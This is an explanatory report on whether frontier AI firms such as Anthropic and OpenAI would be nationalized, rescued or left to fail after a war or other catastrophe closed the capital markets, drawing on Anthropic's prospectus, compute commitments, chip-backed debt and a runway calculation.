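# Nationalization or corporate survival: what would happen to frontier AI firms after a catastrophe

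## What counts as nationalizing an AI firm, and after what kind of catastrophe?

Nationalization is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. Americans have begun to discuss nationalizing the firms that build the most advanced AI, usually because those firms are growing rich and powerful. Far less attention has gone to the opposite case, in which a catastrophe ruins the firms' finances and the state has to decide whether to let them fail.

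Suppose a war between the United States and China closes the stock and bond markets. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI firms, rent much of their computing power and rely on investors to help pay for it. Without new investment, and with some customers no longer buying, one of the two cannot pay for its computers after some months. The cloud company that owns the machines could switch them off or buy the firm cheaply. A bankruptcy court could sell the firm in pieces. The government could lend it money, order it to put work for the armed forces first, or take it over. Each choice would put different people in charge of the firm's AI systems, and they might not keep the firm's safety promises.

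A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, while Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI belong to larger firms with other income. A hyperscaler is a very large cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that owns data centers (buildings full of specialized chips) and rents computing power to others. Google is both, since it trains its own models and rents computing power to competitors.

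A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A government could therefore copy a lab's weights and leave the company with everything it had before, which nobody can do with a steel mill. However, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), a Guardian essay, puts the useful life of a frontier model at months, until a newer one appears. If a state had the weights but had lost the engineers, the weights would soon lose most of their value, unless the catastrophe had stopped everyone else's training too.

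A safety framework is a published policy in which a lab lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example.

### Degrees of state control

Outright seizure is the far end of a long scale. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the word "nationalization" as a poor guide to that scale, and asks instead who has custody of the models, who can approve or block a release and who has the last word on use. Roughly from the lightest to the heaviest, the state has these options:

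1. Procurement terms: the government buys a lab's services and writes conditions into the contract. The lab can refuse and lose the customer.
2. Rated orders: under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law of 1950, the president can issue defense orders that a company must accept and fill before its other business. The defense secretary threatened Anthropic with this law in February 2026, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, recounts.
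3. Minority shareholding: the state owns some of the shares. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).
4. Rescue with control: the state puts in money to prevent a collapse and in return chooses managers, fills board seats or takes a large block of shares. The US government did this in 2008 with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.
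5. Seizure: the state takes possession of a firm's property and runs it, with or without taking ownership. The DPA at first let the president seize private property, as Cecire (2025) notes in a history of the act, but Congress later let that power lapse.
6. Full ownership: the state buys or takes the whole firm. This is nationalization in the strict sense. The state may still hire a private company to run the plant, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated.
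7. A state AGI project: the government directs a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a program in 2024. It could absorb the labs, employ them as contractors or start without them.

This ranking is only approximate. A rated order can immediately change what a lab does, while a small shareholding may change only who receives the dividends.

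That is because a government can control a firm without owning it. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. The government owned no part of Anthropic. According to the Cairo Review, the decision had no settled legal mechanism behind it, and officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies seem to have improvised it together. Beijing has less need to own China's private labs because it can steer them through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power. A company's charter can also give a government this kind of control. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions calls for "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at stake.

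Some people recommend the reverse arrangement, ownership without control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants any public stake held in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with its votes capped or suspended and no power over what the models produce. Kalash worries that a government with money in a lab may hesitate to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. Under this design, the public could own 5 percent of OpenAI, a figure the company has reportedly discussed, and have no say in whether it released a dangerous model. After a catastrophe, ownership would matter most to investors, and control would matter most to people concerned with safety.

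Some writers stretch the word "nationalization" to cover nearly all of this. Kalash counts subsidies, export controls and reliance on government contracts, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* stretches "bailout" in a similar way. It defines a bailout as support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing, but applies the term to tax credits for data centers, direct investments and help with foreign sales, most of which speed up an industry that is already expanding. These broad definitions draw attention to real state influence, but they make it pointless to ask whether a catastrophe would lead to nationalization or a bailout, since both would already be under way. "Soft nationalization" is a better name for growing state control over a firm that stays in private hands. The Cairo Review considers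 nationalization in this sense well under way in the United States, and formal nationalization still distant.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

A lab needs market financing, working data centers, staff who come to work, and a government that can enforce contracts or, failing that, pay and give orders. Which of these survive depends on the catastrophe. Nobody writing on nationalization seems to have classified catastrophes this way, so the entries below are inferences about typical cases, and a particular war or disease could easily differ.

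| Catastrophe | Markets | Data centers | Staff | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional great-power war | Shut, or open only at very high cost | Mostly running in the US, with few new chips | Mostly available | Working, with wartime powers |
| Limited nuclear exchange | Shut for a long time | Some destroyed, more without power | Heavy losses in any city hit, flight from others | Working under emergency rule |
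| Severe pandemic | Badly shaken, perhaps open with central-bank help | Intact but short of operators | Many ill, absent or dead | Working, short of people |
| Nuclear war that destroys much of the state | Gone | Mostly dark | Dead, displaced or out of contact | Fragments |

In a conventional war, the supply of chips would probably fail before the existing machines did. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that company leaders consistently say AI chip manufacturing is the limit on new computing power. It quotes an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, describing TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, as reaching the limits of its capacity. A war over Taiwan could cut off that supply. Data centers might also be attacked. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (FPRI 2025) points out that the Pentagon's command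 networks use the same commercial servers and power supplies as private industry. That gives an enemy a reason to attack the data centers and Washington a reason to keep them running regardless of their owners' finances.

A limited nuclear exchange would also destroy particular places suddenly. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so both could lose much of their staff if that one city were destroyed, while data centers in other states remained untouched. *How will a nuclear war end*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if the first strikes don't cause civilization to collapse, the combatants may keep fighting, even through a nuclear winter (the long cooling that soot from burning cities could cause). A government in that position would still want AI for its forces but would have far less to pay for it with.

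Less has been written about what a severe pandemic would do to AI firms than about the other catastrophes. It would remove workers but leave the chips intact. In 2020 stock exchanges stayed open and programmers worked from home, so a lab could probably survive a similar pandemic. But a disease deadly enough to keep power station and data center crews from working would shut down the lab's computers even if the lab still had money.

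If a nuclear war destroys much of the government, the seven options mostly no longer apply. There may be no treasury to buy a lab and no court to decide who owns it. A surviving army unit or state governor with a working power supply might run a copy of a model regardless of who owns it.

### What others have written

Most of the debate on nationalizing AI assumes a working economy. The Cairo Review expects the US government to first demand reports and tests, then set conditions on training and release, and then bring labs into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. Its list of events that could speed this up includes a model showing a plainly dangerous capability, officials learning of a major training run too late, the armed forces coming to depend on the models, and a rival such as China making a breakthrough, but not a lab being unable to pay its bills.

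The same article's case against a sudden takeover also depends on prosperous conditions. The labs are tied to cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer platforms, and a takeover would raise questions of compensation and liability that nobody could settle quickly. A catastrophe would itself end many of those arrangements and make the labs' shares cheap. This obstacle should therefore shrink just when a government might want to act, although the constitutional questions would remain and the government would have many other urgent claims on its money.

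Advocates and opponents of public ownership mostly share the assumption. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues from the danger of the technology and the power of the men who own it. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the usual reasons for central control as safety, security, job protection and the sharing of wealth. Neither gives rescuing a bankrupt firm as a reason. In a scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Washington seizes OpenAI under emergency powers, but a boom in medicine, science and economic development follows.

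Writing on AI after a catastrophe has the opposite gap. It discusses countries and values but seldom mentions companies. *Would democracy and good values recover* imagines that a country losing the race to superintelligence starts a war in alarm. The war turns nuclear, and the world's population falls below one billion. The post concludes that the usual pessimism about whether the survivors would be democratic is overconfident. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* describes a war with Russia that wrecks the NATO economies and their chip supply, leaving China to lead the creation of AGI. Neither discusses what would happen to OpenAI or Google in such a world.

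Three works come closer. The first, *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, distinguishes a burst bubble that mostly hurts the AI industry from a crash that spreads through lenders, insurers and pension funds to the whole economy. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI firms in either case. If the government gives relief anyway, he wants the public to receive something in return, such as shares. He also wants Congress to turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud. The paper deals with losses from over-investment and sets aside other crises, including national security crises. Its proposals would work only if Congress had time to legislate and the data centers still had electricity.

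Schneier and Sanders call for nationalization if the two independent labs fail in the financial markets. They argue that the labs may never repay their investors, even though millions of people find the products useful, because models are expensive to train and soon obsolete, rival models are nearly interchangeable, and open-source and Chinese developers give similar ones away. They would split each lab between a public body like the national laboratories, which would develop the models, and regulated utilities, which would run the computers. Executives and investors would get no special protection.

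That reasoning applies only partly to a war. Schneier and Sanders describe investors withdrawing because they have judged the business to be a poor one, whereas in a war investors would withdraw from nearly everything at once. A lab's failure would then reveal little about its worth in peacetime, and its owners would have a stronger claim to get it back afterward. Wartime needs would also compete for the $200 billion federal research budget that Schneier and Sanders can point to.

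The third work, a short forum post, does connect war to finance. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asks whether a world war that included Taiwan, together with economic warfare, could burst America's AI bubble while China's industry kept going and took the lead. One commenter doubts that China would gain, because a halt in trade could cripple AI development in both countries, and attacks on power grids could do so before anyone used a nuclear weapon against a city. Both the post and the comment are speculation about the race between nations, and neither discusses who would own the American labs afterward.

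Any answer about the firms must therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Company filings and reported contracts show what the labs owe and how soon, statutes and court decisions show what a president may order, and earlier wars and financial crises show what governments did with companies they considered essential. The debate on nationalizing AI suggests why a government might take over a lab. Conclusions drawn from combining these sources are inferences, and the precedents fit loosely because they involve steel mills, railroads, banks and car makers, whose most valuable assets were not files that an official could copy.

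## Who pays for frontier AI, and what do the labs owe?

Until recently, the public knew about the independent labs' finances only from leaks and company announcements. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, which a company must file with the US market regulator before it sells shares to the public. It filed fuller versions on November 2 and 10 and completed the sale on November 20. OpenAI is still private, and most figures about its finances come from anonymous press sources, so they deserve less trust.

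### How the money goes round

Investors buy shares in a lab or lend to it. The lab uses that money and its revenue from customers to meet its compute commitments, which are multiyear contracts for computing capacity that the lab often must pay for even if it doesn't use it. A cloud company then builds the data centers, either from its own profits or by borrowing against the lab's promise to pay. Some companies that sell the chips and the capacity also own shares in the lab, so part of their investment comes back to them as sales.

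Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of it on their cloud services, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that critics call these arrangements "circular deals".

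The complaint is only partly fair, because Anthropic also earns a great deal from customers. But the circular financing would matter in a catastrophe, because a handful of companies would be deciding at the same time whether to keep investing in the lab, keep building for it, and insist on being paid.

### What Anthropic earns and holds

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times its revenue in the same months of 2025. About 80 percent of it came from business customers who pay by usage (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can use less or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than its revenue in the second quarter alone.

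Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of it, and 48 percent came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic owes these companies money, so in a crisis they would be tempted to hold back some of the revenue they collect, if their contracts allowed it.

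Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the same six months. Less than a third of this went on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A lab in trouble would save little by stopping training, because it has already bought the capacity and would face almost the same bill with its machines idle. Without that bill, it could live off its customers in normal times, since Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers (66 cents after marketing and partner fees).

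Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. The charge came from convertible notes, which are loans to the company that the lender can swap for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $693 million. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and, in the third, an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

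Anthropic still has most of the money it has raised from investors. By June 30 it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The newsletter thezvi takes this as proof that Anthropic is in good financial health. That is true of its finances so far, but Anthropic has agreed to pay much larger bills from now on.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold. He has also said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That protects the company against a disappointing year, but a war in which many customers stopped buying would probably fall outside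 the range of forecasts.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The largest contracts, with the terms on which Anthropic can leave them, are these:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some capacity from 2026 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
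| SpaceXAI (xAI, inside SpaceX) | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | For missed targets or a serious breach |
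| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

Tom's Hardware compiled most of this list from the first public version of the prospectus, but the Google figure is the higher one from the amended version. The minimums in these contracts are binding. In an earlier confidential draft, quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

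The press has added these contracts up in several ways, and the totals differ by a factor of two.

The lowest figure, about $450 billion, is from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. It covers only cloud agreements and excludes chip leases. Kahn's figure of $475 billion covers much the same thing and matches the sum of the Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda contracts, using the earlier figure of $114.5 billion for Google.

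The $518 billion that Reuters reported in September covers deals with six partners in the confidential draft, including Broadcom's leases, but Anthropic later enlarged some of them. About 80 percent of that sum was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, almost exactly the amount left after subtracting the SpaceXAI and AMD deals.

UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), citing Fortune, puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. The total includes $417 billion in agreements and $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

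Tom's Hardware added up every deal that Anthropic named, counting maximums and estimates in full, and got a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating a similar total from MarketWatch as fixed debt, because that total includes possible spending as well as firm commitments.

Anthropic left the total for its data center commitments blank in October and filled it in on November 2, at $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. The new figure is the best one because it comes from the company and covers purchases and leases through 2045, including deals that the first filing did not describe. About $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion was not firm, because it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, according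 to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The earlier total also excluded the $125 billion to $150 billion of chips expected from 2028.

In a crisis, the payment dates would matter more than the total, because a lab's runway, meaning how many months it could pay from cash in hand, depends far more on the next year's bill than on sums due in the 2040s. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 30, 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If Anthropic kept earning at its third-quarter pace for a year, it would take in about $68 billion, slightly less than the next year's bill for computing and infrastructure alone.

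A catastrophe might also cancel some of the commitments if suppliers failed to deliver. Nscale and Lambda are "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI chips and have no older cloud business to support them. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million. It has no financing agreed for its Anthropic contract, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), and if it delivers late, Anthropic may be able to leave without owing anything. The industry analyst Nick Patience reports that Lambda has already missed a deadline, so Anthropic may terminate $34.9 billion of that contract. He also reports that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, another neocloud, yield around 15 percent, a rate lenders demand when they think a company may not repay. If the capital markets closed, these companies would probably fail before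 Anthropic did. Anthropic would then owe less but have less computing power in later years.

### Debt secured on chips

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies carry the machines on their balance sheets and can borrow to pay for them because Anthropic has promised to rent them.

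Some of these owners are companies that lenders set up only to borrow money, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. One such company has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so Broadcom is in effect backing loans that pay for its own sales.

A second deal, worth $63 billion, came on the day of the prospectus. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone provide the money. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom must cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, 2026). For example, if Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the total to the guaranteed $29 billion. The lenders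 would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom could lose at most about $43 billion on the deal.

Much therefore depends on what used chips would be worth after a catastrophe. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers Google-designed chips harder to lease again than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. In an ordinary slump that would hurt the lenders. But a war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would make every installed chip scarce, and the lenders might then recover more, provided that they could find a buyer with money and a working data center. Google would be one candidate and the government another. After a nuclear exchange or a pandemic that left data centers without power or operators, the same chips might be worth almost nothing. (These are inferences, since the loans have never been through a default.)

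Anthropic also borrows directly. It owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes on June 30, and it has a $15 billion credit line from banks. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, according to thezvi. It can issue up to $77 billion more in convertible notes: $42 billion to Broadcom, $20 billion to Google and $15 billion to Amazon.

That $77 billion comes with conditions, so it may not be a reliable reserve in hard times. Google's money depends on performance targets, and Amazon's is also conditional. The Broadcom notes, which cover lease payments, normally cost 9 percent a year. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and the notes may convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price. The credit would become more expensive just as customers were leaving, and any conversion would give Broadcom more of the company for each dollar.

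Such guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system, as the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Fortune. If a lab failed, Broadcom, the banks and the data center builders would also lose money, and a government might worry more about them than about the lab.

### The share sale, and suppliers as shareholders

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its share sale at $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set ten days earlier. Buyers took 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron,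 Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC.

Anthropic therefore took in about $117.6 billion before fees. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, so it should now have somewhat less than $250 billion, depending on what it has spent since. If a war had closed the markets in October, the company would have had about half as much.

Anthropic was partly lucky to be able to sell shares at all. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that several technology companies had recently dropped plans to list and that borrowing had become more expensive for the industry. Investors were nervous even after the sale went well. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day but were down to about $88 shortly after the market opened the next morning, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Falls Over 9% Day After Record IPO*.

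Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. At the offering price, each stake was worth more than $100 billion. Both companies also rent computing to Anthropic, sell its Claude models to their own customers and build models that compete with Claude. If Anthropic collapsed, they would lose an investment, a computing customer and a product they sell, so they have strong reasons to keep it in business. But its collapse would also remove a competitor, and they would be well placed to buy its remaining assets.

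Their shares give them less control than these sums suggest. The seven companies in the November placement bought Class N shares, which have no vote until the holder sells them, and Google and Amazon also hold shares of this kind. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The suppliers therefore cannot tell Anthropic what to do in good times, but if Anthropic missed its payments, they would gain power over it because they own or control many of the machines it runs on.

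Foreign states also have money in the labs. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, was one of the lead investors in a 2026 funding round for Anthropic. OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. A sovereign fund might keep paying after private investors stopped, because it answers to a government and can wait years for a return. But it might also move its money home if the war reached its region, and the US government might refuse money from a state it did not trust. If OpenAI lost such a partner, it would have to cover a larger share of Stargate's cost.

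### OpenAI

Reuters (2026) reported on December 1, citing The Information, that OpenAI was on course to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027. The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion, which implies about $35 billion for 2026. If a catastrophe kept revenue at the 2026 level and OpenAI still spent what it had planned, the 2027 shortfall would be about $110 billion. OpenAI would surely cut some spending, so that figure is an upper bound for this case, but it shows how much the plan relies on growth.

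OpenAI ended the third quarter with annualized revenue of $50 billion, up 77 percent from a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. AI stocks fell on that report because investors had thought the figure was much higher. In July, The Information put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centers at more than $665 billion. Outsiders cannot break that total down as they can Anthropic's, so it may include deals that OpenAI could cancel.

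Investors are still funding OpenAI, though with less than it reportedly wanted. In March it raised $122 billion from a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. In September Bloomberg reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion more, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November 6 it had received $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, with up to $9 billion to follow. Even the full $20 billion would cover less than half of the cash it expected to burn in 2026. Investors may have balked at the price, or OpenAI may have chosen to raise less before its public listing, which it plans for 2027.

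A catastrophe before that listing would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic. Anthropic has already raised its money from the stock market, and its business nearly covered its costs in the second and third quarters. OpenAI needs new money soon even without a catastrophe.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division get their money from their parent companies' advertising and other businesses, and don't raise their own. Muppidi and Huang note that the parent companies have the cash and credit histories to buy chips and build data centers themselves. If lenders stopped lending, Google could delay its next data centers and keep DeepMind running on the ones it has. It could also move computing power from a failing cloud customer to its own researchers.

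A closed market could still hurt these companies, however. Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion in the week of Anthropic's prospectus, which suggests that it plans to build more than it wants to pay for from profits. Advertising revenue falls in recessions and would presumably fall further in a war. Anthropic has also promised to pay Google $121.3 billion, so trouble at Anthropic would leave DeepMind's parent with unpaid bills and a smaller shareholding. Still, a parent with other income can choose how much to spend on AI each year, while an independent lab has already committed to most of its spending.

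xAI is somewhere in between. Its parent, SpaceX, raised about $86 billion in its own share sale in June and has income from rockets and satellites. The AI division itself has lost more than it has made, and one of its important customers is now a competitor. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, as Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus. After later additions the payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

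Either company can cancel that arrangement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. This is the largest bill Anthropic could drop quickly in an emergency. SpaceX would then lose the income just when it needed it. But SpaceX might prefer to cancel first and use the machines for its own models or for the armed forces.

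## How long could a lab last if war closed the capital markets?

Stock exchanges have closed in wartime, usually for weeks or months. On July 31, 1914, three days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading because European investors were selling American shares and bonds to bring their money home. Bond trading resumed at the end of November and share trading on December 12, with minimum prices that the exchange kept until the following spring. The United States, still neutral, therefore had no official share market for four and a half months. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Moscow's exchange stopped share trading for less than a month, though Russia then kept most foreign holders from selling.

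A private company may be unable to raise money on a stock exchange even when the exchange is open. In 1918 the US government's Capital Issues Committee discouraged share and bond sales that didn't help the war effort, so that savings would go into war bonds. In a similar war, officials might discourage a lab from selling new shares while its existing shares still traded every day, unless they counted AI as war work.

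In March 2020 the American markets stayed open but nearly stopped working. The S&P 500 index of large companies fell 34 percent between February 19 and March 23, and for some days investors seeking cash sold even US government bonds, which they normally buy in a panic. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to near zero on March 15 and promised to buy at least $700 billion of bonds. On March 23 it removed the limit and said it would also buy company bonds. Strong companies were soon borrowing record amounts, before the Fed had bought a single corporate bond. Companies with bonds rated below investment grade, as Anthropic's are now, had to wait until the end of the month. The S&P 500 was back at its February peak by August 18.

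The Fed could calm that panic with money because the pandemic had left factories and data centers intact, but a central bank can't replace the chips that would be lost in a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that such a war would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. Missing chips account for much of the loss. We can use the estimate to judge roughly how much poorer a lab's customers would become, but not how long investors would stay away.

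China might also cut off the chip supply without a war. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, discusses Eyck Freymann's idea that Beijing could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. Ferguson compares this with the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed in 2026 mostly with threats and a few drones and mines. In such a crisis, the exchanges might stay open while the supply of new chips stopped.

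The 2026 war with Iran did not cut AI firms off from investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and Anthropic raised money privately in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Observer. Anthropic's IPO in November broke the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Several other technology companies, however, dropped their plans to list. The year's fundraising is also weak evidence about a war with China, because Iran doesn't make AI chips and its war with the United States left the American financial system working.

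### The order in which the shock would arrive

New equity would disappear first, on the day the markets closed. OpenAI is the most exposed to this loss because investors who hadn't yet signed on to its $20 billion funding round could walk away. At the start of December, it was still trying to close the round and had given investors more time, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

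Lenders would pull back over the following days and weeks, mostly by refusing to renew loans as they came due. This would hurt the labs less directly than one might expect. OpenAI had no debt to refinance in the middle of 2026 and was spending only $46 million a quarter on property and equipment, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). A credit freeze would reach it through the companies that borrow to build its data centers.

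Customers would cut their spending over the next few months. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that around 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices to switch from paying by usage to multiyear contracts with a minimum spend. Those contracts would slow the fall in spending, provided the customers could still pay. Military and cybersecurity work might grow. Ferguson notes that the US armed forces already used Anthropic's Claude model in their operations against Iran.

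After that, suppliers would start to fail. A young cloud company with half-built data centers and expensive debt might last a few quarters. Power and chips would be the last to run short in a purely financial crisis, because installed machines keep running for years and a shortage of new ones matters only when the next data center needs them. But an attack on the grid or on a data center would make power and chips run short first, and a lab could then be unable to run its models even with billions in the bank.

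### Anthropic's runway

A rough formula for the runway is:

$$\text{runway in months} = \frac{\text{cash}}{\text{committed compute} + \text{other fixed costs} - \text{remaining revenue}}$$

Everything below the line is an amount per month. If revenue covers the costs, the lab isn't using up its cash and the runway has no end. Anthropic's compute bill rises over time, so it is more accurate to apply the formula in two stages than to use an average. The assumptions are these:

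- The markets close on January 1, 2027, and nobody gives Anthropic new equity or credit. No lender can demand early repayment.
- Anthropic has $245 billion. This is its September cash and short-term investments plus the money from the November share sales, less about $4 billion for fees and spending since.
- The compute bill follows the schedule that EconoTimes reports: $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or $5.9 billion a month, and then $380.9 billion over the 39 months to the end of 2030, or $9.8 billion a month.
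- Other costs are $1.5 billion a month. In the first half of 2026 they were about $1.3 billion a month, which included partner fees that shrink with revenue and pay in shares that uses no cash. The company has grown since then.
- Revenue drops at once from its third-quarter pace of $5.65 billion a month and stays down.

If revenue halves, to about $2.8 billion a month, Anthropic is short by 5.9 + 1.5 − 2.8 = $4.6 billion a month through September 2027. Nine months of this use up $41 billion and leave $204 billion. From October the shortfall is 9.8 + 1.5 − 2.8 = $8.5 billion a month, and the remaining cash lasts 24 months. In total, the money lasts 33 months, until around the end of September 2029.

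The table gives the same calculation for other falls in revenue. The last two columns change one assumption each.

| Fall in revenue | Runway on the payment schedule | If the compute bill never rose above $5.9 billion a month | Without the November share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but no growth | 50 months | 141 months | 29 months |
| 25% | 40 months | 78 months | 23 months |
| 50% | 33 months | 54 months | 20 months |
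| 80% | 28 months | 39 months | 16 months |

In these cases, Anthropic runs out of money mostly because it has stopped growing. Even if it kept every customer, its money would run out in early 2031, because it has ordered far more computing than its present revenue can pay for. Losing four-fifths of that revenue would bring the date forward by less than two years. The later bills don't look exaggerated, since Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals alone would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, or $8.6 billion a month.

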